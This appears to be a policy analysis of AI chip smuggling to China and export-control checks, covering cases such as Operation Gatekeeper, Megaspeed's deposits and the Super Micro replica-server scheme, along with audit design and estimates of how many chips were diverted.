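Operation Gatekeeper, a US investigation made public in December 2025, shows how differently a seller and a bank can see the same purchase. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, Alan Hao Hsu, of Missouri City, Texas, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200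 chips. The authorities seized more than $50 million worth of chips.

Prosecutors charged two other businessmen. Fanyue Gong, a Chinese citizen living in Brooklyn, owned a technology company in New York. Benlin Yuan, a Canadian, ran the Virginia subsidiary of a large IT company in Beijing. Each allegedly conspired separately with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company and a Chinese AI company. According to the complaint against Gong, intermediaries obtained chips by claiming that the customers were in the United States or in countries that needed no licence, and workers at American warehouses then replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company, "Sandkyan". Prosecutors say that Yuan helped organise inspectors for the relabelled goods and agreed to tell them not to mention China. The sellers' end-user checks evidently failed, and no check on the buyer's papers could have caught the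 relabelling, because it took place after the sale. Hsu admitted his crimes, but the claims about Gong and Yuan were still allegations when the department announced them.

Hao Global received more than $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China. The Texas prosecutors' announcement presents this as an allegation, while a second release from the U.S. Department of Justice states it as fact. Court documents describe one transfer in detail. The Wire China reports that a company called Fortune Global wired $1.5 million to Hao Global on 15 January 2025. Two days later, Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as the deposit on his $55.6 million order for baseboards.

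Lenovo would have had little reason to question the payment itself, which presumably came from Hao Global, the company on the order. The price, about $23,000 a chip, was not unusual. The earlier transfer was odd, but only the banks that handled it could see it. If Lenovo had asked for recent bank statements, it could have seen the same sum come in from a third party and go out again within two days. It could then have asked why Fortune Global was paying when the end user was supposedly an AI company in Thailand, and how Hao Global would find the other $54.1 million.

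The traced transfers tied Hsu's purchases to funders in China, but they could not prove smuggling on their own, because a Chinese company may lawfully pay for chips that stay in Texas. Prosecutors also had evidence that shipping papers had been falsified to misdescribe the goods and their recipients, and that shipments had gone to China and Hong Kong. The transfers account for a little under a third of the $160 million. Some of the rest may have come from other countries, and some of the chips may never have been paid for in full.

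It is unclear whether a bank's report helped start the case. The Justice Department credits BIS, Homeland Security Investigations and the FBI. It does not mention a bank, but the confidentiality rules could explain that.

### Megaspeed's $2.9 billion in deposits

Megaspeed's accounts are the most striking published example of a balance sheet that should have prompted questions. Culper Research, an American short-seller, drew attention to them in May 2026, when it had bet against Nvidia's shares and stood to gain from alarming readers. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Culper Research Is Short NVIDIA Corp* reproduces Culper's summary, which cites Megaspeed's financial statements. According to those statements, the balance sheet grew from $33 million at the end of 2023 to $3.0 billion a year later. Nearly all the growth came from $2.9 billion in "refundable deposits received" from a depositor the accounts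 did not name. Megaspeed's subsidiaries owed it about the same amount, which suggests it had passed the money on to them.

| Ratio | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in total assets | $3.0 billion ÷ $33 million | About 91 times in a year |
| Share of funding from refundable deposits | $2.9 billion ÷ $3.0 billion | 97% |
| Share left for the owners' capital and all other debts | $0.1 billion ÷ $3.0 billion | 3% |
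| Share of assets owed by subsidiaries | $2.9 billion ÷ $3.0 billion | 97% |

The growth figure is the most dramatic but probably the least useful, because legitimate AI cloud companies can grow as fast. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, advised the lenders on a loan of up to $3.1 billion to Zankore, a Southeast Asian company launched that year to build Nvidia-powered data centres. Zankore had named backers, including Nvidia and the telecoms group Ooredoo, and lenders including Citigroup and ING, any of whom a seller could have called. Megaspeed's accounts left out the source of its deposits, and its owners had little of their own money at stake. A careful seller would have asked who the depositor was and what it expected in return.

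The available records point to Alibaba, through its Singapore subsidiary Apex. The links vary in strength:

1. Apex owed Alibaba $4.2 billion in loans on 31 March 2025, roughly matching its advance payments, according to the filings Culper cites.
2. Apex signed a service agreement with Megaspeed in January 2024 and paid it up to nearly $474 million on 18 June, as Stanciuc (2026), in *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*, relays from Bloomberg. Megaspeed's imports of Nvidia chips began within a week.
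3. Speedmatrix's pledge to Apex dates from the same day. Cheong and Liang (2026), in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, confirm this from corporate records and found the pledge still active in November 2026.
4. Culper attributes to Aivres $4.0 billion of Speedmatrix's $4.6 billion in imports between December 2024 and January 2026.

The $474 million payment accounts for only about 16 percent of the $2.9 billion. Internal records that Reuters reviewed may explain much of the rest. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) describes an entry for a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion on 615 computing systems, in transactions involving Apex. But the records cover 2024 and 2025, so Megaspeed may have received some of that money after the balance sheet was drawn up.

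Culper alleges that Alibaba financed Megaspeed "secretly". That word seems too strong, since Singapore's registry names Alibaba as Apex's parent and Malaysia's registry shows the pledge, though a seller would have had to check both. The financing still exposes a weakness in ownership checks. Culper quotes Nvidia's assurance that Megaspeed had "no China shareholders", which could be true of a company that depended on Chinese money.

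The records Reuters saw do not show that the chips went to China or who used the computing power. Chinese companies could generally rent chips abroad at the time, and a large deposit from a future tenant fits that business well. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) reports agreements with Apex for computing capacity through 2028, which would be odd if the servers were about to be diverted. Both companies deny wrongdoing. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation. Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases, but they warned her for giving inaccurate information that played down her role. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six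 other people.

The same deposit would matter more to a seller today, because the November 2026 rule depends on what the seller knows about a data centre's Chinese customers. A seller that learned of a $2.12 billion deposit from an Alibaba subsidiary could hardly claim not to know who the tenant would be. If Apex's systems were racks of 72 Blackwell chips, as their price suggests, five would be enough to cross the rule's threshold.

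### When a large deposit is normal

Neoclouds are young companies that rent out AI chips. They wait for a guaranteed customer before buying the chips, according to Bloomberg's source close to Alibaba. CoreWeave, one of the largest, disclosed when it went public in 2025 that its customers typically prepay 15 to 25 percent of a contract's value. A seller that refused every buyer holding large deposits from its own customers would turn away much of the industry.

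The size of the deposit can still be informative. Apex's came to about $3.4 million a system:

$2.12 billion ÷ 615 ≈ $3.4 million

Megaspeed's records also list an order for 440 Blackwell systems at $1.52 billion, which works out to almost the same amount. If the systems were similar, the customer's deposit covered roughly their full price. The comparison with CoreWeave is rough, because a contract for several years of computing is worth more than the machines. But a tenant that has paid the full price of the machines has more reason than most to want control of them, and the seller should ask what happens to them if the contract ends early.

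A seller should also check that the buyer's revenue comes from outside its own corporate group. Megaspeed's records include about $300 million in cloud-services agreements between its Singapore and Malaysian subsidiaries. Corporate groups often make such agreements for tax or accounting reasons, but the agreements are not evidence that anyone outside the group wants the computing power.

### Intermediaries, bank secrecy and late accounts

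A company's bank statements show who paid it, but not where the payer got the money. Hao Global's statements would have led Lenovo to Fortune Global, but finding out who funded Fortune Global would have required that company's bank records. The Wire China found regulatory filings in which one of Fortune Global's suppliers described it as a subsidiary of another company, Shengda. Shengda did not respond to questions, and Fortune Global's website went offline after the reporters got in touch.

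Privacy law generally stops a reseller from getting a buyer's bank records without the buyer's consent. Banks in Singapore and Malaysia may not disclose a customer's affairs except in circumstances the law lists, such as with the customer's consent or under a legal order. The reseller can make consent a condition of sale, but that covers only the buyer's own account. A company further up the payment chain has no contract with the reseller and no reason to consent.

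Police can follow the money much further. Tom's Hardware's *Singapore cops seize $42 million mansion, freeze $772k bank account* reports that Singapore charged two people, Jenny Lim and Aaron Woon, with money laundering in an investigation into servers allegedly sent to China. Investigators said each had accumulated more than $926,000 in criminal proceeds in a bank account. Police could freeze money and seize property, but only after the servers had allegedly left.

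Published accounts also come out too late to inform many sales. A private company in Singapore generally has seven months after its financial year ends to file them, so Megaspeed's 2024 accounts were not due until the end of July 2025. Nvidia had already put the company on its "no sell" list in June. When the shipments to Speedmatrix began in December 2024, a seller who checked the latest annual accounts would have found the $33 million balance sheet, which did not show the deposits.

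Those older accounts still gave a seller reason to ask where Megaspeed's money was coming from. Aivres's $4.0 billion of sales over 14 months averaged about $286 million a month, nearly nine times Megaspeed's total assets at the end of 2023. A seller that compared the two figures would have known that the money was coming from somewhere else, and could have asked for current management accounts and the depositor's name before shipping.

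## Audits and site inspections

Most of the checks described so far happen before the servers ship, and they rely heavily on what the buyer says. An audit tests afterwards whether what the buyer said was true, or whether the seller did its checks. An inspector at the data centre can discover that a server is missing, which a review of owners, orders or payments will not show, but a buyer with advance notice can prepare for the inspection.

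### Three kinds of audit

People use the word "audit" for three different jobs:

- In a site inspection, somebody goes to the data centre and looks for the servers.
- In a document trace, an auditor picks a random sample of chips and follows their paperwork from the manufacturer to the building where they should be running.
- In a KYC compliance audit, a reviewer goes through the seller's files to see whether it vetted its customers properly.

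The effectiveness ratings in the table come from Avellar and Grunewald, who based them on judgement and not on trials.

| Audit | Who can do it | What they examine | Cost | Access needed | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site inspection | BIS, an outside auditor or the seller's own staff | Servers, serial numbers, inventory records | Travel and staff time, perhaps $3,000 a visit | Entry to the data centre | High |
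| Document trace | BIS, an outside auditor or the seller's compliance staff | Licences, invoices, waybills, warehouse receipts | Staff time, though software can do much of the matching | Business records | Low |
| KYC compliance audit | An outside auditor, with BIS reviewing the results | Customer files, red flags and how the seller resolved them | Staff time | The seller's files | Medium |

In a document trace, the auditor first checks that the licence, purchase order, invoice and end-user certificate list the same parties, quantities and destination. The auditor then compares them with the carrier's tracking data, the air waybill and the receipts from the warehouse that took delivery. Any of these documents can be forged. The trail also tends to stop at the first foreign resale, because the later records belong to companies that have no duty to show them to an American auditor. Avellar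 and Grunewald therefore think the method's practical use is to confirm that US companies and their foreign subsidiaries aren't selling directly to prohibited customers.

A KYC compliance audit would show whether the reseller that sold 40 servers to the young Malaysian company had traced its owners, and what the reseller did when the ownership chain led to the British Virgin Islands. It would also look for self-blinding, meaning deliberately avoiding information about a customer. It can't reveal a customer's lie that a careful seller believed. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS require a report on every customer that buys more than a set number of chips in 12 months. To catch sellers that leave customers out, BIS software would compare the reports with licences and shipment records and list any missing customers.

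### What inspectors do at the site

Avellar and Grunewald propose that, before an inspection, the company send its export licence, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks, the receiving logs and the names of everyone who will accompany the inspectors. The inspectors would then locate a random sample of the servers, photograph them and report any discrepancy.

Inspectors may not know how many servers to expect. BIS's records show how many a company has received in total, which may differ from how many should be in a particular room. Its record-keeping rules do not require most buyers to keep an inventory log, but data centres in its Validated End User programme, which approves trusted buyers in advance, must keep one and report twice a year.

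A cheaper alternative to a visit is for an auditor to direct the data centre's staff over live video, telling them which rack to open and asking them to hold up a code. Avellar and Grunewald rate this moderately effective, partly because AI can now generate convincing live footage. They think more highly of another cheaper method, which is untried. BIS would name a chip by serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send it to a nearby US embassy or consulate, which would need staff who can recognise a replica or a swapped label.

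BIS rates its own end-use checks "favourable" if the end user is complying with the rules, "unfavourable" if there are signs that it isn't, and "unverified" if the officer couldn't complete the check, for example because the company could not be found. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) covers 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023. BIS rated 544 of them favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94, or 14 percent, unverified. The checks covered many kinds of goods, so the rates for AI chips may well differ.

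The inspector general found that specialists chose shipments for visits without first assessing risk. One considered shipments up to 12 months old, while another considered shipments up to five years old. The inspector general also found that officers did not always give the evidence they collected on visits to the supervisors who decide the rating. Parisa Salehi, a lawyer and former inspector general of the US Export-Import Bank, describes another audit that found BIS was not effectively monitoring some checks on exports to China and Hong Kong.

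BIS also notifies the foreign government, the company or both before a visit. Inspectors often need to give this notice to get in, but it gives a dishonest buyer time to prepare the warehouse.

### The $2.5 billion Super Micro case

Prosecutors say this happened in Southeast Asia in 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* summarises the indictment, unsealed in March 2026, of Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. Liaw co-founded Super Micro, sat on its board and was a senior vice president. Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The indictment names neither Super Micro nor the buyer, which it calls Company-1.

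According to the indictment, Liaw and Chang told executives at Company-1 what to order. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them to its facilities in Taiwan. The servers then went to Company-1 in Southeast Asia, and a logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, of which $510 million worth went to China in roughly three weeks in April and May 2025.

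*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which follows the indictment closely, reports that Super Micro's compliance staff noticed the growth in orders, put holds on shipments and began audits. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor, agreed with Company-1's executives how to manage access during audits, and helped to produce false leases suggesting that the company had enough data-centre space for the servers it was buying.

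Super Micro audited Company-1's stock in August 2025. By then the real servers were in China, and the conspirators had filled a rented warehouse with non-working replicas. Fortune (2026) reports that there were thousands of replicas and that the conspirators organised a team on site to set them up.

The audit evidently did not expose the replicas, because the group used some of them again for a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025. Before the officer arrived, Sun and another broker unpacked the replicas, used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers, and put the replicas back in Super Micro's boxes. The warehouse's surveillance cameras filmed them. According to Avellar and Grunewald, one defendant pretended to be an assistant from a local law firm during the visit.

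The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced on 8 December that a new indictment in the case adds Shuwei Shao, Megaspeed's alleged middleman. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), which draws on that announcement and Associated Press reporting, reports that Super Micro put a compliance hold on Megaspeed around late February 2025, about four months before Nvidia stopped selling to it. Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass the company's compliance process. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers for Shao through a Japanese company, and texted that Megaspeed was the real buyer. In July he wrote to Shao, "Boss, can you quickly order 256 servers?"

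AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Liaw denies the charges. He has pleaded not guilty and awaits trial in New York. Chang and Shao are fugitives. Sun's plea makes it much more likely that the scheme existed, but it doesn't settle what Liaw knew or did.

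Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, as the company noted in its March statement, *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026). Its chief executive, Charles Liang, has said that the defendants deceived the company too. Two independent directors are leading an investigation with outside lawyers and forensic accountants. The company could still face a civil case, since BIS can count an employee's knowledge as the employer's and Liaw sat on the board. In theory, the maximum fine is twice the value of the sales, or about $5 billion.

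The compliance staff saw the orders growing, stopped shipments and asked for audits, but a senior vice president was working against them and the evidence they received was false. Fortune (2026) quotes a comment that the scheme was apparently "not detected by the compliance function", which is a little unfair to these staff.

### How to make an inspection harder to fake

According to prosecutors, almost everything the auditors saw came from people who wanted the sale to go through. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) advises auditors to ask who supplied each piece of evidence and what pressure that person is under. By that standard, the leases, labels and guided tour were all weak evidence.

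A working server would have been much stronger evidence, because a replica with the right sticker still can't run a program. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment works and check labels for tampering. For firmer proof, they recommend verifying a powered-on chip's identity using the cryptographic key that its manufacturer built into it. If a warehouse doesn't have the power to run even a few servers, the inspectors could choose one and switch it on at a data centre.

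The auditors could also have asked why the servers were in a warehouse at all. The $510 million would have bought about 1,700 of them at $300,000 each. At the rental price used earlier, $2 an hour for each chip and 70 percent use, leaving them in boxes would cost their owner a lot of money:

1,700 × 8 × $2 × 24 hours × 0.7 ≈ $457,000 a day

Servers are sometimes stored legitimately while a building waits for its power connection. An owner losing so much on idle servers should be able to name the building and the connection date, and the landlord and the electricity company should be able to confirm both. A call to the real landlord would probably have exposed the false leases.

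Within the seller, too, staff who profit from a sale shouldn't choose the auditor, arrange the visit or be able to lift a hold. At Super Micro, one such employee outranked most of the people he would have had to persuade. A KYC compliance audit might have helped even though the customer's file was full of convincing documents. The reviewer could have asked who requested the release of each hold and what new evidence had justified the release. The reviewer could also have searched for orders that resembled a blocked customer's, such as 1,000 servers for a Japanese company that had never bought so many.

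Other sellers may have the same problem. ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in August, including one from Nvidia and two from Super Micro.

Inspectors would also benefit from giving less notice and asking for the building's camera recordings. The footage of Sun with the hair dryer was better evidence than anything the visit seems to have produced. A seller would have to secure the right to recordings and short-notice visits in the sales contract, because the buyer has little reason to agree once the hardware has shipped.

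### Servers that leave after the inspection

All these precautions would fail against a buyer who shows the inspector real, working servers and ships them elsewhere afterwards. In December 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had obtained thousands of Nvidia's Blackwell chips this way. According to its anonymous sources, intermediaries installed the servers in data centres in countries that could lawfully buy them, and the equipment suppliers inspected and approved the sites. The intermediaries then took the servers apart and sent the pieces to China.

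Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such "phantom data centers" and called the idea far-fetched, though it promised to pursue any tip. No court has tested the claim. Still, the method requires less deception than the Super Micro scheme, because the servers, their labels and the building are all genuine on the day of the visit, and the buyer only needs to know that nobody will come back to check.

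A return visit can reveal whether the buyer has moved the servers, if the buyer can't predict when it will happen. With an inspection every January, the buyer could move the servers in February and have 11 months before anyone noticed. It might also borrow similar servers for a week the following January to pass the inspection, so inspectors should check serial numbers as well as count machines.

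Evidence from outside the site also helps. Avellar and Grunewald point to Iraq, where the International Atomic Energy Agency failed to detect a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s while relying heavily on inspections of individual facilities. The agency later began to consider all the information it had about a country. An inspector of AI servers could similarly combine findings from a visit with information from Chinese tender notices or a customer's repair requests.

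### How many servers to check

An inspector rarely has time to examine every machine. Suppose a buyer received 100 servers and has sent 20 of them to China. The inspector picks 10 serial numbers at random from the seller's list and asks to see those servers. The chance that all 10 are among the 80 still in the building is:

(80 ÷ 100) × (79 ÷ 99) × … × (71 ÷ 91) ≈ 9.5%

So the inspector finds at least one gap about 90 percent of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

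| Servers missing out of 100 | Check 5 | Check 10 | Check 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 30% |
| 5 | 23% | 42% | 84% |
| 20 | 68% | 90% | Over 99% |
| 50 | 97% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Small samples are good at detecting large diversions but often miss small ones. That suits export control fairly well, since a buyer who wants to supply a Chinese AI company has to move a lot of servers. But a buyer who diverts five servers at a time from many sites would often escape detection.

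The inspector must choose the serial numbers to check from the sales list. Picking 10 machines while walking along the racks would not reveal whether any others are missing. The buyer should not learn the chosen numbers in advance, because it could then make sure that those machines are in place.

The calculation also assumes that the inspector can recognise a missing server. If replicas stand in for the 20 and the inspector spots a replica only one time in ten, each check has a 2 percent chance of exposing the fraud instead of 20 percent:

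1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

Examining 30 servers in the same superficial way would raise that to only about 45 percent. Switching on ten servers would be more effective.

### How often to visit

The timing of visits follows similar arithmetic. Suppose that each month an inspector has a fixed chance *p* of visiting a site, independent of earlier visits, and that a visit always reveals a diversion. The chance of discovering it within six months is:

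1 − (1 − *p*)⁶

For this to reach 95 percent, (1 − *p*)⁶ must equal 0.05, so *p* is about 0.39. Each site needs a 39 percent chance of a visit every month, which averages between four and five visits a year. If each visit has only a 90 percent chance of success, as in the example of 10 servers, the monthly chance of a visit must be about 43 percent.

Random inspections require more than twice as many visits as inspecting each site exactly every six months. The extra visits keep the buyer from ever being sure that the next month will pass without an inspection, whereas a buyer would learn a fixed schedule.

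Even at 39 percent, discovering a diversion takes about two and a half months on average, and the servers will probably be in China by then. But the seller can stop the next shipment, and the buyer's managers may face prosecution. In the Super Micro case, most of the $2.5 billion was in later shipments that an early discovery could have prevented.

### Seventy inspections a month

The same target, 95 percent within six months, underlies the estimate by Onni Aarne and Grunewald of about 70 inspections a month for every million chips. They put the cost at about $2.5 million a year, or $2.50 a chip. That implies about $3,000 a visit:

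$2.5 million ÷ (70 × 12) ≈ $3,000

This figure seems low if inspectors have to fly in, but reasonable for a local firm that spends a day at the site. The overall conclusion doesn't depend on it much, because even at $15,000 a visit, the cost would be about $12.50 a chip each year, which is tiny next to a chip's price of more than $30,000.

The estimate is much more sensitive to the number of sites. If every site needs a 39 percent chance of a visit each month, 70 visits cover about 178 sites, so a million chips would have to be housed at about 5,600 per site. The next table shows how the cost grows with fewer chips per site.

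| Chips at each site | Sites per million chips | Visits a month | Yearly cost at $3,000 a visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,600 | 178 | 70 | $2.5 million |
| 320 (40 servers) | 3,125 | About 1,230 | $44 million |
| 8 (one server) | 125,000 | About 49,000 | $1.8 billion |

Inspecting a site costs almost the same however many servers it holds. Four or five visits a year cost about $14,000, which is 0.1 percent of the price of 40 servers but nearly 5 percent of the price of one. A small reseller probably could not afford them.

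In reality, large cloud companies own most AI chips, so the average is probably closer to the top row than the bottom one. Aarne and Grunewald also assume that inspectors visit sites with more chips more often, which is efficient but has a hidden cost for smaller sites. Suppose that 900,000 of the million chips sit at 50 large sites, and the other 100,000 at about 312 sites with 40 servers each. The inspectors could divide their 70 visits like this:

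| Sites | Visits a month | Chance of at least one visit in six months |
|---|---|---|
| 50 large sites | 27 | 99% |
| 312 small sites | 43 | 59% |

Averaged over all the chips, the chance of detection is the promised 95 percent:

0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 59% ≈ 95%

But diverters who know that inspectors concentrate on large sites will prefer small ones, where they have about a 40 percent chance of going six months without a visit. Raising the chance of a visit in that period to 95 percent at small sites as well would take about 150 visits a month in total. That would cost $5.4 million a year, which is a poor reason not to do it, but finding enough competent inspectors might be harder than finding the money.

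The estimate also assumes that inspectors know where the sites are. They are least likely to know about sites belonging to resellers' customers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS create a central registry of chips and their owners, but they doubt that every foreign government and re-exporter would cooperate.

### Accredited private auditors

BIS could not make this many visits itself, so Aarne and Grunewald propose that private companies do it for profit:

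1. BIS accredits audit firms and approves each one's plan for inspections.
2. For certain goods, the importer must hire one of these firms. BIS could make this a condition of a licence, or exempt importers that hire an auditor from needing a licence.
3. The auditor visits the sites, mostly at random, and reports signs of a violation to BIS.
4. BIS penalises an auditor that doesn't carry out its plan.

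The auditors might be accountancy firms, inspection companies such as SGS and Bureau Veritas, chip manufacturers or new specialists. Aarne and Grunewald estimate, with high uncertainty, that three BIS employees could set up the scheme in two to five months and that 6 to 14 could run it. They expect competition to produce cheaper ways of detecting diversion. The exemption has probably become more attractive since November 2026, when buyers in Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries began to need licences.

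The importer chooses and pays the auditor, which may discourage the auditor from reporting violations. An auditor that reports a client to BIS loses that client, and may find that others prefer a more lenient firm. Research on other kinds of audit gives some support to this concern. Breuer, Le and Vetter (2023), in *Audit Mandates, Audit Firms, and Auditors*, found that when the law requires audits, the extra demand comes from smaller companies with little interest in a good audit, and that smaller audit firms with less experienced staff meet it. *Contagious Deregulation*, a study of US federal grants, recommends subsidising auditors' costs and reducing their incentive to be lenient. The average auditor in its data had only 3.8 clients, so losing one would be a significant loss.

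Aarne and Grunewald reply that BIS approves the plans and can punish auditors that ignore them. That deals with auditors who skip visits, but it does less about a friendly auditor who makes every visit and looks at the wrong things.

Audits seem to work better when the audited firm doesn't choose or pay the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment at 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, which normally hired their own pollution auditors. Under that system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when the true share was 59 percent. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to pass a plant that should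 have failed, and the plants then polluted less.

BIS could copy most of this. Importers would pay a fee into a common fund, and BIS would assign the auditors. BIS should also rotate them, because *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) found that auditors tended to report fewer labour violations at factories they had visited before. Chip and server makers look like a poor choice of auditor, because they would be inspecting their own customers.

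BIS would still have to check the auditors' work. If it repeated one visit in 20, chosen at random and soon after the original, it would make about 42 visits a year for every million chips, which it has the resources to do. An auditor who had passed a warehouse of replicas would then run a real risk of being caught within weeks.

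## What these checks have caught and missed

Sellers rarely disclose the orders they refuse, so nobody can work out what share of diversions their checks stop. The available evidence is estimates of how many chips reached China despite the checks, and court cases that show how particular orders passed or failed them.

### How many chips got through

The fullest recent estimate is *Diversion and resale*, which the research group Epoch AI published in April 2026. Its median estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s were smuggled to China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Equivalence is based on computing capacity, so a B200 counts as a little more than two H100s. The median is roughly a third of China's AI computing capacity. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

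Every smuggled chip has to leave the lawful supply chain and then find a buyer in China. Epoch AI estimated the two halves of the trade separately, and in theory they should give the same number:

- **Diversion.** Epoch AI listed 12 allegations from indictments and press investigations, leaving out attempts known to have failed. It lowered the total to allow for false or exaggerated claims, then raised it to allow for diversion that nobody noticed. The median was 530,000.
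- **Resale.** Epoch AI multiplied the number of vendors in China's grey market by the chips each might sell in a year, then added an allowance for chips that bypass these vendors. The median was 700,000.

The 12 allegations add up to about 280,000 H100-equivalents. The Super Micro case accounts for half of that and Megaspeed for about 40 percent, but neither figure is firm. Prosecutors allege that most of the $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers went to China, but the only amount they specify is $510 million. The Megaspeed figure is the gap between the at least 136,000 Nvidia chips it imported and the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia counted at its sites. Some of the missing 50,000 could have been in transit or in storage.

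The biggest uncertainty is how much diversion has gone unnoticed. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have detected about 25 percent, a figure influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. It gives a range of 10 to 80 percent in the main text and 10 to 60 percent in a footnote. To see how much this matters, suppose that 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really were diverted:

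- If 10 percent was detected, the total is 1.5 million.
- If 25 percent was detected, the total is 600,000.
- If 80 percent was detected, the total is about 190,000.

The resale method has a similar weakness. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so vendors advertise and reporters can count them. Newspapers found between 70 and 100 vendors in 2024, but Epoch AI had to assume how many chips each one sold, and its assumed range was 204 to 12,000 a year.

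The table compares Epoch AI's estimates with two others, from the Washington think tank CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk. It counts actual chips, regardless of their speed.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 66,000 to 440,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 | 191,000 to 1.0 million |
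| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 | 211,000 to 1.1 million |

The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks because they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took its assumptions about vendors largely from CNAS. Five of the 12 allegations also appear in Epoch AI's evidence for both methods. If CNAS misjudged the size of the grey market, the other two estimates probably contain some of the same error.

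Later research has added cases without producing a new total. C4ADS (2026) used trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth $13.4 million in total and $268,000 on average, about the price of one server. C4ADS thinks its findings almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips that the records named explicitly.

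### The prosecutions so far

Two of the larger cases became public after Epoch AI's estimate. On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people with illegally selling 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips to Chinese customers. The prosecutors called a senior Nvidia manager surnamed Zhang the "central figure", according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026), which summarises Financial Times reporting. This is the first known indictment of an Nvidia employee over illegal exports.

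On 1 October US agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns a technology company in California's San Gabriel Valley. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) describes an alleged scheme that used false paperwork and shipments through third countries.

The table lists these cases with the main earlier ones. "Alarm" means the first warning that is publicly known.

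| Case | Value or quantity | Type of seller | What got past the checks | Who raised the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers for "Company-1" (US) | $2.5 billion | Server maker | False end-user records and replica servers | Server maker's compliance staff |
| Singapore fraud cases | $390 million | Server makers | Alleged false statements about the end user | Anonymous tip to police |
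| Greg Lui (US) | Over $300 million | Small technology company | Alleged false paperwork | Not public |
| Thai end user (US) | $170 million | Server maker, through a reseller | A signed certificate, until the review | Server maker and chip designer |
| Operation Gatekeeper (US) | $160 million | Server maker, among others | A false end user | Not public |
| ALX Solutions (US) | Tens of millions of dollars | Server maker | An end user that could not be found | Probably a BIS end-use check |
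| Megaspeed orders through Shuwei Shao (US) | Over 1,000 servers | Server maker | An order in another company's name | Server maker's compliance staff |
| Taiwan | 130 servers | Staff of a chip designer and a server maker | Not public | Not public |
| Janford Realtor (US) | 400 chips | Electronics company | The supplier was allegedly part of the scheme | Not public |

Sun, the contractor in the Super Micro case, pleaded guilty in October 2026, a year after Hsu did in Operation Gatekeeper. Most of the other claims are still allegations. The Singapore figure combines two entries in Epoch AI's list, for $140 million and $250 million.

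Epoch AI's list, which totals 157,000 chips, does not include the Lui, Shao and Taiwan cases. At $300,000 a server, Lui's sales would come to about 1,000 servers. Together the three cases might involve 17,000 chips, which would add about a tenth to Epoch AI's total if all were delivered.

### Who raised the alarm

Grunewald found that the decisive warning came from outside the seller's routine checks. The table only partly supports this. In three of the nine cases, the server maker's own staff were among the first to object. Outsiders were among the first in two others. BIS probably exposed the missing end user in the ALX case, and Singapore's home affairs minister said police there had acted on an anonymous tip. The public record doesn't show who noticed first in the remaining four.

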